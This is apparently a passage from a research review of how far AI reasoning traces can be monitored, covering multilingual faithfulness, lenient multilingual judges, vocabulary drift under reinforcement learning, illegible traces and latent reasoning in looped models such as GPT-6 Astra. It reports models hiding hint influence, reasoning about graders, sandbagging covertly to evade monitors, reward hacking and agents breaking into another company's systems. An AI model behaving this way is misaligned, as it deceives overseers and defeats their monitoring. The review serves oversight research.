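The conclusion therefore rests mainly on the planted errors, which were in the last line, where copying is most likely. Garcia found that small models tend to repeat the last result, even after correct reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model may be better in English at detecting that the last line contradicts the earlier steps. If so, its greater "reliance" in German or Thai is a failure to detect the contradiction, and is weak evidence of how well the trace reflects its reasoning.

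This may also explain why the results differ from those of Resck and colleagues, who found no general rise in reliance on mathematics and logic. The one-word mistakes in their tests could fall anywhere in the trace. They also looked for a gradual change as training text became scarcer, whereas the divide in the 32-billion-parameter model is mostly between English and all other languages, including German.

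Zhao and colleagues also swapped traces between languages. They gave the 14-billion-parameter R1 model a question in one language with the trace it had written for the same question in another, and had it answer immediately. Accuracy on the Chinese questions fell from about 88% to 40% with Telugu traces, and accuracy on the Telugu questions rose from under 30% to 87% with Chinese traces. This is stronger evidence that the model relies on its trace than the planted errors are, because the swap replaced the whole argument, and the answers mostly followed the new one.

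The language of the question still made some difference. With the same Swahili traces, the model got 33% of the English questions right but 26% of the Swahili ones. Translating Swahili or Telugu traces into English before inserting them also usually improved its accuracy. The translation kept the argument roughly the same, so the model seems to make better use of an argument in English.

### Hints that never appear in the trace

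Tests with hints are less encouraging. Resck and colleagues cite *The fragility of chain-of-thought monitoring across typologically diverse languages* (Onyame and colleagues, 2026), in which models almost never mentioned adversarial hints in their chains of thought.

The results of such tests depend heavily on the kind of hint, so this result is hard to compare with those of other studies. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the share of influential hints that reasoning models acknowledged ranged from 35.5% to 79.4%, depending on the type of hint. An experimenter would have to use the same hints in every language to measure the effect of language itself.

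A model can rely heavily on its reasoning trace and still not mention a hint that influenced it. Suppose a prompt says that a professor favours option B. The model might write a trace that lists only points in favour of B and never mentions the professor. Deleting the trace would change the answer, but a monitor checking the trace for outside influence would find none.

Zaman and Srivastava tested whether a hint can influence a model's answer through a trace that doesn't appear to mention the hint. They took such traces, written by models that had seen a hint, and paired each one with the original question, without the hint. If the hinted answer becomes more likely, the influence must have come through the trace. With the professor hint, the hinted answer became more likely for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Some of these traces also made the other options less likely.

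The model they used to detect mentions of the professor found only 31% of the traces that contained one, so some of the traces counted as having no mention may have had one. When they repeated two of their other tests using only traces without any of the hint's wording, the findings held.

A study of Persian by Yazdani and colleagues (2026) found that faithfulness depended more on the dataset and the model than on the prompting language, but it used a language model to judge faithfulness. Resck and colleagues object that such a judge can assess only whether a trace appears to support the answer, not whether the model used it. The objection is fair and applies in every language, because a one-sided case for the model's answer would appear to support it even if the model had not used that reasoning.

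### Asking for the explanation in English

An overseer who can't read Hindi could ask the model to explain itself in English. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects explanations in short classification tasks. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters labelled a text in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali, copied out the words that supported the label, and wrote an explanation in the same language or in English. The researchers then masked the copied words, and if the label stayed the same, it hadn't depended on them.

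On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, masking the cited words changed 72% of the Qwen model's labels when it explained its Hindi answers in Hindi, but only 46% when it explained them in English. Its accuracy was about 81% either way. Masking changed fewer labels with English explanations in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, though five of the differences could be due to chance. The words cited in English explanations often matched human annotators' choices better, so these explanations could look more convincing while being less faithful.

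In one hate speech example, the model's Chinese explanation cited a Chinese slur, and masking the slur and the words around it changed the label. Its English explanation left out the slur and cited the general hostility in the rest of the sentence, but masking those words did not change the label.

The models gave these explanations after choosing a label, so the explanations are not chains of thought. A model that reasons in English from the start might use the English text to reach its answer. But the experiment shows that asking for a more readable language can change which evidence a model reports, even when its answers are equally accurate.

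### Monitors reading other languages

Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring may be most informative in languages with little training text, because models rely on their reasoning more often in those languages. The benefit also depends on how well the monitor reads them. Most of the evidence on monitors' reading ability comes from models that grade finished responses, a related but different task from looking for misconduct in a reasoning trace.

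In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* by Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), eight such evaluators scored the same content in 23 languages. They tended to give higher scores in languages with less training text, with gaps of about half a point on a five-point scale. They still picked the better of two responses, often with over 90% accuracy, so the usual test of whether an evaluator picks the better response would not reveal these gaps.

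The problem appears when an overseer accepts everything above a fixed score. With one threshold for all languages, acceptance rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. In one example, an evaluator scored a response that accepted the premise of "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The English version got −4.51, below the threshold, and the Ukrainian version got +3.57, above it. Two newer models showed the same bias, including GPT-4.1 mini, which had a gap of about 20 points on safety questions.

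Setting a separate threshold for each language would help, but software has to identify the language first. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English text, and the software labelled 44% of these mixtures as English. The evaluator then accepted 75% of them instead of the intended 50%.

If monitors are similarly lenient towards traces, they would miss more misconduct in these languages but raise fewer false alarms. On OpenAI's measure, a monitor that flags 90% of cheating cases and leaves 80% of honest ones unflagged scores 0.72. If the same monitor flags only 50% of cheating cases in Swahili but leaves 95% of honest ones unflagged, its score falls to 0.475. Greater reliance on the trace would offset this drop only if it made cheating much more visible.

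Judges can also contradict themselves across languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models correct answers in up to about 20 languages per task and asked whether the answers were correct. Agreement between a model's verdicts in different languages averaged about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and it was lowest in languages with little training text. This average probably understates the judges' consistency, because a measure that adjusts for chance can be low even when nearly all verdicts are the same. GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the answers on one task but scored 0.14.

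Model judges' agreement with human judges can also vary by language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in which agreement was significantly lower in Bengali and Odia.

The languages where reliance is highest may also be the ones with the least to monitor. In Yoruba, the models that Resck and colleagues tested got 31% of their usable answers right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. A model that struggles with multiple-choice questions in Yoruba is unlikely to plan elaborate misconduct in that language. A trace might still help an overseer see why an answer is wrong, if the monitor can follow it.

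An overseer could also translate the trace into English before giving it to the monitor. This might help, because a model in the swapped-trace experiment got more from Swahili and Telugu reasoning after it was translated. But translation could lose details that matter, such as a slur or an ambiguous phrase. To test this, an experimenter could plant the same hints in each language and give the same monitor both the original traces and the translations.

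## How reinforcement learning changes the wording of reasoning

Reinforcement learning can shift a model's reasoning from one human language to another and change how the model uses words within a language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a mild example from a small Llama model trained on school mathematics problems, which wrote about the cost of a dog to mean the cost of grooming the dog. The paper also reprints a stranger passage, which the evaluation organisation METR found in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. It includes the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", and then the ordinary "Now final code steps".

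### Why the wording can drift

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example traces token by token, so any departure from their wording counts against it. Reinforcement learning for correct answers has no such examples. The model's expected reward on a question is:

reward = sum over all possible traces of (probability of writing the trace) × (probability of then giving the right answer)

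The wording of a trace affects the reward only by changing how often the model reaches the right answer. In the television problem, an English trace and a line of gibberish receive the same reward if both reliably lead to 7.2%. The reward also applies to the whole trace, so training makes every token in a successful trace more likely, including tokens that didn't help the model reach the answer.

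Sullivan and Koller measure drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human text and the model's text, which grows as the model becomes less likely to write what a person would write. They prove that drift has no upper limit when training rewards only the answer, but that supervised fine-tuning limits it. The proof shows only that drift is possible. Other research suggests that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the model it started from. Sullivan and Koller therefore expect drift mainly on tasks the model can't already solve, where it has to discover new ways of reasoning and may pick up new wording as it does.

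The test used three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, each trained separately with reinforcement learning and with fine-tuning, using five random seeds per method. Three other small models then predicted the final answer from part of a trace, without seeing the question. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and its traces were about equally easy to follow after either method. The Llama and Gemma models started below 10% accuracy, and their traces were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. For these two models, separate reinforcement learning runs were also worse at following each other's traces than separate fine-tuning runs were, so each run may have changed the traces in a different way.

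These results come from only one set of problems and three weak models. After reinforcement learning, Llama still solved 23% of the problems and Gemma 12%, so some traces may have been hard to follow because the reasoning was poor. The gap remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. But the fine-tuned versions had all learned from the same written solutions, which would make their traces easy for one another to follow in any case.

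Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They take this to suggest that developers can't make reasoning more monitorable without losing performance on hard new tasks. The theorem doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the trace. Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the traces they would write but gives a wrong answer only 1% of the time. Its drift is:

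0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.01) ≈ 0.14

If the model improves until it is wrong once in a million attempts, its drift rises to about 1.06, even though the wording of its reasoning hasn't changed. Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection and reply that if a model writes human-like wrong reasoning on a task people usually fail, and then gives the right answer, it must be using the words differently than people do. That is fair for such a model, but a model can also improve by writing reasoning like that of the best human solvers.

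Rewarding better reasoning can also change its wording. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes adding rewards for verifiability and causal importance. The resulting traces had more concrete steps and explicit calculations, but less varied language than traces from supervised fine-tuning.

### Ordinary words with new meanings

The best-documented drift in a large model's reasoning comes from OpenAI's o3. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that targeted only capabilities and came before any safety training. As this training went on, the model wrote more and more about how someone might be grading or watching it. In one test where it was instructed not to use code, it wrote "They can inspect vantage of conversation" while considering whether anyone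 would notice if it did.

Early in this training, o3 rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more often to refer to oversight or grading outside its scenario. It also used "Redwood", apparently after the research organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. Across five tests for scheming, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI".

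A reader can easily spot nonsense like "Ear illusions" and know that something is missing, but "scoreboard" looks like an ordinary word. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find terms like it. A monitor could read such a trace without difficulty and miss that the model was discussing how to satisfy its grader.

The Decoder reported that an earlier study of scheming in OpenAI's models found that "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared far more often in the models' reasoning than in ordinary web text. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, the odd vocabulary increased even faster on capability tests such as GPQA than on alignment tasks. The words therefore probably don't exist mainly to hide misconduct, because answering a chemistry question involves none.

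### Unreadable traces in open models

Outsiders can't read o3's full reasoning, so most independent research uses models with downloadable weights. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared the legibility of traces from 14 models. GPT-4o scored each trace, with higher scores for less legible text.

DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave a coherent final answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Among models trained the same way, larger ones tended to produce less legible reasoning, and legibility fell as questions got harder. Jose also cut traces off where they became illegible and had the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggested the models got some use out of text that people couldn't read.

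In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspected that the R1 results came from a faulty installation. R1 is an open model that anyone can run, and Jose had used a hosting company called Targon. One of Targon's R1 traces contained "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". nostalgebraist thought this looked like tokens picked almost at random, unlike the odd but recurring vocabulary of OpenAI's models.

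The rerun used Jose's code and the same 100 GPQA questions, with three traces per question, but a different host, Novita. R1's average illegibility score was 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the paper. Only three traces scored as high as 5, and GPT-4o described all three as moderately legible.

| | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Illegibility score of 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Illegibility score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
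| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The Targon column comes from nostalgebraist's analysis of Jose's data. Its illegibility percentages differ slightly from those in the paper, but the hosts differ from each other by much more. Both hosts apparently ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference between them.

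The accuracy figures suggest that the fault was in Targon's hosting. On the questions where Targon's traces had been least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. If the strange text were R1's natural and most effective way of reasoning, one would expect Targon's answers to be more accurate than Novita's. DeepSeek no longer offers R1, so nobody can check either host against an official version.

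Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also knew of complaints that GPT-4o had given high illegibility scores to text that was only hard to follow. Another forum post, *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, also describes trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and problems with using a model as the judge.

The remaining evidence is mostly that models make some use of illegible text. Jose pointed out that such text could help a model while still being worse than readable reasoning, and nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun can't rule this out. But the 53% drop is hard to interpret, because cutting a trace where it becomes illegible also removes any readable reasoning that came later. In another of Jose's tests, with 100 traces for each of 100 questions, legibility correlated very little overall with correctness.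 Jose thinks the QwQ results may depend less on the host, but isn't confident.

The rerun doesn't affect the o3 findings, since those come from OpenAI's own records of its own model.

### Four explanations

Odd wording might be an efficient private dialect. If an unusual phrase helps the model's next steps more than plain English would, reinforcement learning will tend to favour it. Jose also raises the possibility of steganography, a code that hides information in the text, which would produce similar results in most tests. An efficient dialect should use fewer tokens for the same reasoning, but text that looks compressed to a person may not use fewer, because a common English word is usually a single token while an invented abbreviation may take two.

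The wording might instead change because training reinforces phrases that happened to appear in successful traces, even if those traces would have succeeded without them. Sullivan and Koller found that each run drifts in its own direction, which fits this explanation slightly better than efficiency, although many different wordings could be equally efficient.

Some of it comes from faults in decoding (the step that picks each token) or in hosting, as R1's probably did. Some may be notes that only look strange to outsiders, like a person's hurried notes. Sullivan and Koller quote a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which means that only owners can merge. A programmer could probably work this out, because programmers say that a change "lands" when it joins the main code.

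These explanations predict different results when an experimenter edits the odd passages and leaves the rest of the trace alone.

| Explanation | Effect of removing the odd passages | Effect of rewording them in plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient private dialect | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls, or the trace needs more tokens |
| Leftover habit | Little change | Little change |
| Decoding or hosting fault | Little change or an improvement | Little change or an improvement |
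| Notes that look strange | Accuracy falls | Little change, if the editor understands them |

A habit of the model and a fault in its hosting or decoding would produce much the same wording, but an experimenter can tell them apart by running the same model on another host or with other decoding settings. The wording should disappear only if a fault caused it.

A fault in a model's reasoning can also become a recurring pattern. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes random tokens that briefly interrupt the otherwise normal reasoning of a model with 8 billion parameters. In one case, while working out where some brackets belonged, the model wrote "outer parentheses", then an unrelated Chinese character, then "might not be needed".

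At such points, the model usually had a sensible next token available, most often "the". Its three most likely tokens typically had a combined probability of about 70%, with the rest spread over very many unlikely tokens. Because the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probability, it occasionally picked an unlikely one. The text that followed mostly continued as if that token weren't there, so the answer could still be right. When it was, training rewarded the trace and made the random token more likely next time. In the worst test version of the model, the researchers' filter flagged 19.9% of responses. They recommend min-p, a decoding rule that excludes tokens far less likely than the most likely one.

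This is good evidence that useless text can persist and become more common when training rewards correct answers. It explains isolated random tokens much better than it explains "watchers", which has a fairly consistent meaning.

### Tests on deliberately altered traces

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, developed three measures that could help distinguish the explanations. Each one compares the probability of the model's original answer before and after a change to the whole trace. Necessity removes the trace. Paraphrasability has GPT-4o mini reword it. Substantivity replaces it with a trace of the same length from an unrelated task. If *p* is the probability with the original trace and *q* the probability after the change, the necessity score is:

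necessity = (ln *p* − ln *q*) / −(ln *p* + ln *q*)

If removing the trace lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, necessity is about 0.91. If the probability stays the same, necessity is 0. Substantivity uses the same formula. Paraphrasability reverses the sign, so the same drop after rewording the trace would give a score of about −0.91.

To check the measures, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to have known faults. One version learned to write its reasoning in a code that replaced numbers and key terms with other words. Another received the answer in the prompt and only had to justify it. A third wrote reasoning about an unrelated task before answering correctly. They used three kinds of puzzle, such as counting business days between two dates, that a similar model rarely solved without a chain of thought.

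The measures largely worked as intended. Rewording the trace hurt the version that wrote in code, and removing it made little difference to the version that already had the answer. However, the effect of rewording was clearest early in training and faded later on some puzzles.

A private dialect should score like the coded version, with high necessity and negative paraphrasability. But applying these measures to o3 or R1 wouldn't show which explanation is right. They change the whole trace, so a trace with useful English and a few useless odd phrases would look healthy. Hurried notes could also look like a code if GPT-4o mini misread them while rewording them. Liu and colleagues warn that removing or replacing a trace can inflate a score because the result is unlike anything the model saw in training, which could make even a useless habit seem necessary.

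It is still unclear whether odd phrases such as "Ear illusions" do anything for the model. The decisive experiment would remove or reword only the odd passages in a model that acquired them through reinforcement learning, on a host known to run it correctly. No published study appears to have done this. For now, a fault in how the model was run is the best explanation for most of R1's illegible text, while o3's odd phrases have consistent meanings and look more like private notes.

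### Whether weaker models can follow

A trace can use ordinary words and still be hard to follow because it skips steps. Skipped steps matter for monitoring because the monitor is often smaller and cheaper than the model it checks. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 traces from 12 open reasoning models on mathematics, graduate science and law school admission puzzles.

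Two small models received the first few per cent of a trace, then progressively more, and tried to finish the problem each time. The trace's transfer utility is their average accuracy across all lengths, so a trace scores well if it helps the small models early and keeps helping. In a separate test, small monitors judged whether traces were correct. The last column of the table gives their F1 score on real mistakes in mathematics, which combines the share of wrong traces they flagged with the share of flagged traces that were actually wrong (1 is perfect).

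| Model | Average accuracy | Transfer utility rank (of 12) | Monitors' F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 0.63 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 0.85 |

Across all the models, the more accurate ones tended to have slightly lower transfer utility (a correlation of −0.39). Roytburg and colleagues describe the best-performing models as the hardest to follow, but that fits GPT-OSS much better than Kimi or R1. Kimi and R1 are both accurate and easy to follow, so capable models can write traces that weaker ones can use.

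Trace length seems to matter a lot. GPT-OSS-120B writes concisely, while Kimi and R1 write long, repetitive traces, and longer traces generally had higher transfer utility. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. But length seems to be only part of the explanation, because the ranking stayed fairly similar when the researchers adjusted for it and when they used only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared.

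The F1 scores partly reflect differences in the mistakes, since a stronger model probably makes subtler ones. When the researchers planted similar errors in every model's traces, GPT-OSS-120B's score rose to 0.83, much closer to Kimi's 0.93 and R1's 0.90. Transfer utility still predicted how well the monitors did on mathematics. On the science questions, it did not predict their performance once the researchers adjusted for length, probably because small monitors don't know enough science to check the facts.

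R1's high rank is also some evidence that its reasoning is normally readable. But Roytburg and colleagues measured transfer utility on problems that all the large models solved, and Jose found that legibility was worst on hard problems.

### Reasoning in private and in the answer

Many reasoning models write their chain of thought in a separate thinking channel, which developers often hide from users or replace with a summary. Researchers who can't see it sometimes ask the model to reason in its visible answer instead. This reasoning might be easier to monitor, because developers train models to write visible answers for human readers.

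*The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, compared reasoning in the thinking channel with reasoning in the output channel across six models. The channels differed in how much the model talked to itself, planned its reply, checked its work, backtracked and announced the structure of its writing. For some models, one or two of these features were enough to tell the channels apart with over 90% accuracy. The channels differed more on harder questions and when the reasoning changed the final answer.

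The researchers also gave models covert tasks, such as deliberately underperforming, and made them aware that a monitor was reading. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without being caught 47% of the time when it reasoned in its visible answer, and 8% when it reasoned in the thinking channel. Models selectively left out explicit statements of their intentions when they reasoned in the visible answer. Models that followed planted hints were also much harder to detect when they reasoned there.

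A model can therefore write clear prose that reveals less than its messier private reasoning. Results from visible reasoning may also underestimate how much a monitor could learn from the thinking channel. They are a poor substitute for results from that channel, at least for covert behaviour in models that know they are being monitored.

### Models from late 2026

Nobody appears to have published figures on how readable the reasoning is in models from the second half of 2026. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in September that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing" in the Astra class of models, which includes GPT-6 Astra. The piece gives no measurements.

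The first reason is that models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other models and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of training pressure. The second is that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and the third is that they can do much more without writing any reasoning at all. None of the three reasons concerns strange vocabulary.

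Even if newer traces were easy to read, it would be hard to tell why. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which OpenAI accidentally gave the scoring models access to the chain of thought. Anthropic made a similar mistake with several models, including Claude Opus 4.6. A scoring model with access to the reasoning may reward traces that read well, so clear English from these models is weak evidence of how traces would read if training rewarded only the answer.

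## Reasoning that is not written down

A model can work through several steps without writing them down, using only its internal activity, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Researchers call this latent reasoning. It leaves a monitor nothing to read, whereas a monitor can at least try to read a trace in Greek, Python or o3's odd vocabulary. Every model does some latent reasoning, and recent models do much more than older ones.

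### Why long reasoning goes through the text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use results only from the layers below it, for the current token and earlier ones. A result that first appears in layer 30 can therefore reach layer 5 only if the model writes it down as a token, which enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass.

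Before a 40-layer model writes anything, its longest chain of dependent computation is 40 layers, however long the question is. If it writes 200 tokens and then answers, the chain can run through 201 × 40 = 8,040 layers. In the Collatz procedure, where each number depends on the one before, getting from 27 to 1 takes 111 steps. A 40-layer model that did one step per layer without writing anything would get only about a third of the way, unless it had memorised the answer.

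*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for monitoring on two reasons why a model's reasoning may be visible. The paper was written by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations. The first reason is necessity, meaning that on a hard enough task the model can't finish without writing down intermediate results. The second is propensity, meaning that a model may write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

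When a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a task, the text must contain something the model uses, but people may not be able to understand it. Korbak and colleagues thought people usually could, because models learn from human text first and tend to keep using words as people do. A readable trace may still leave out the part that matters, as it did in Bürger and colleagues' thyroid diagnoses. The need to write out reasoning also offers no protection against harmful acts that take little thought. An agent would probably need a lot of planning to copy its own weights out of a company unnoticed, but it could delete a database with one command.

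Models also write out their reasoning from habit on easy tasks that don't require it, but training can change this habit. For example, a penalty on long traces might teach a model to leave out important steps. Models have often announced their misconduct in phrases such as "Let's hack", and it is unclear how much they did so because they needed to write out their reasoning and how much from habit. If it was mostly habit, past successes in monitoring are weak evidence that monitoring will work on future models.

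### Dots that help

Extra tokens can help a model even if they mean nothing. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers on artificial puzzles, such as checking whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Models that wrote a row of dots before answering solved puzzles that they failed when they had to answer immediately.

The dots gave the models more room to work in parallel. Checking one set of three items doesn't depend on checking another, so a model can do many of the checks at the same time, in the passes that produce the dots. The dots can't lengthen the chain of dependent steps, because they are all identical and carry no result back to the first layer, so they would be little use for the Collatz problem.

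The models learned to do this only with training designed for it, and Lanham and colleagues had found that dots did not help an ordinary model. The result is therefore mostly of historical interest, but it shows that a model can benefit from the length of a trace without using its words.

### Looped layers and vectors

Recurrent depth lengthens the chain without any writing. A model with this design, also known as a looped transformer, produces each token as follows:

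1. The first layers turn the incoming token into internal activity.
2. A block of middle layers processes that activity.
3. The output of the block goes back in as its input, and the same layers process it again, for a number of rounds.
4. The last layers turn the result into the next token.

If the middle 20 of 40 layers run three times, each token passes through 10 + (3 × 20) + 10 = 80 layers. This adds no parameters, but it lets the network carry out up to twice as many dependent steps before it outputs a token. The network can then keep some intermediate results in its activations that it would previously have written out.

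A more radical design, which Hao and colleagues described in 2024, passes reasoning on as vectors, or lists of numbers. An ordinary model ends each pass by choosing one token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, and the lower layers of the next pass receive nothing else from its final layer. In the vector design, the model instead feeds the whole vector from its final layer into the first layer of the next pass. A vector can carry far more information than a token, including several partly developed options at once, but it isn't in any language.

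The table compares these designs for the same 40-layer model.

| What the model does before answering | Longest chain of layers | What a monitor can read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | The answer |
| Writes 200 dots | 40 | Dots and the answer |
| Runs its middle 20 layers three times | 80 | The answer |
| Writes 200 tokens of reasoning | 8,040 | The reasoning and the answer |
| Passes on 200 vectors | 8,040 | The answer |

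A lightly looped model still has to write out its reasoning on any long task. This model would have to run its middle block 401 times in a single pass to match 200 written tokens. A model that passes vectors forward instead of text never has to write, so the argument that long tasks force a model to write out its reasoning no longer applies to it. In earlier tests, small looped models did write reasoning that was useful to monitors.

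People worry about looping largely because of what it could lead to, since developers can keep adding rounds to a looped model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who also worked on the 2025 paper, fears that developers will scale up this kind of reasoning until models do almost all their reasoning internally. Greenblatt helped investigate a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the company Hugging Face, and says the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

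### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used a technique that would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results.

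Pachocki replied that the depth of current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That is about as large as the change in the looped example above, and very far from reasoning in vectors. Some critics were relieved. Others had argued from the start that a little looping is much like adding layers, which developers have always done.

Whatever the cause, Astra showed a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, according to passages from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The system card gives results for three monitors. One sees the inputs and the chain of thought, one sees the inputs, actions and outputs, and one sees all of these. Even the monitor with full access did significantly worse on Astra than on the previous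 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

Monitorability fell on some tests but stayed almost perfect or close to Sol's on others, and the monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than before. This suggests that the trace has become less useful for monitoring, while the model's conduct is no harder to see. Actions are a poor guide to motives, though, and OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour if later models show similar declines.

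The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra without written reasoning and estimated that it could solve mathematics problems that take people about 30 minutes, far longer than for any earlier GPT model. One critic had expected 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general ability.

The test problems behind the 30-minute figure may have been in Astra's training data. Such contamination can inflate scores on any benchmark, but it would be a more serious problem here because a model that remembers an answer needs no written steps, so memory would look exactly like silent reasoning. The institute also had little time for testing and didn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent. OpenAI doesn't offer the mode without reasoning to the public, so outsiders can't repeat the test on new problems.

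Even if the estimate is right, a task that takes a person half an hour does not necessarily require a long chain of steps from a model. A model that knows more shortcuts can do more in the same number of layers. For example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time could take a person several minutes, but someone who knows the formula gets 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050 almost at once.

Astra may not be a special case. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests show a weakening of several of the properties that make models monitorable.

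### Capability or architecture

OpenAI attributes the drop to Astra's greater intelligence. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper and by then at OpenAI, gave this explanation and ruled out both changes to the architecture and direct training pressure on the chain of thought.

Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also doubts that looping is the cause. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. Raschka compares this to the GPT-5.6 family, where Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret.

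This explains Astra's shorter traces well, but not the fall in monitorability at most output lengths, where the monitor had about as much text to read as it did with Sol. Astra may do harder reasoning in the same number of tokens, but then its traces would still be less informative for their length.

Critics have other reasons for doubt. The drop is much larger than the earlier trend would suggest, and apparently nobody predicted it from the growth in capability. Recurrent depth is also a known change that would contribute to such a drop, even if OpenAI considers its effect small. And in March 2026, OpenAI found that further training made models less able to control the form of their reasoning, whereas Astra is much better at this than its predecessors. Something other than capability has probably changed if more training used to lower this ability.

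Some critics also noticed that monitorability fell most in tests where the reasoning could be held against the model, such as those involving destructive actions or health advice. If greater intelligence were the cause, it would presumably affect harmless tasks too. But the tests also differ in how much written reasoning they require, and that alone may explain the pattern.

Other causes are possible. Astra's training text may include many accounts of AI companies reading chains of thought. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that training can also put indirect pressure on the chain of thought. The same network writes the chain of thought and the final answer, so rewarding answers that look good may also change how the chain of thought reads.

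OpenAI has information that its critics lack, including how many times Astra's layers loop. But its explanation is not reassuring, because if capability caused the decline, every better model will be harder to monitor, whereas OpenAI could undo the effects of looping or a training mistake in its next model. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to train two models that differ only in whether their layers loop, and compare their traces at equal capability.

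### What pretraining contributes

In a broader OpenAI study published in November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) looked at pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-written text. They measured two proxies for monitorability rather than monitorability itself: how capable a model is without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the form of its chain of thought.

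| Factor | Effect |
|---|---|
| Better prediction of text after pretraining | More capable without written reasoning |
| Some changes to the architecture | More capable without written reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Training on text written by models | Can increase control over the chain of thought |

The second row partly supports the critics because it confirms that architecture can matter. But it is also consistent with what OpenAI said about Astra, where the change may have been too small to have much effect.

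The first row concerns perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive tokens has a perplexity of 4 on them. On average, it was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and developers have spent years reducing it.

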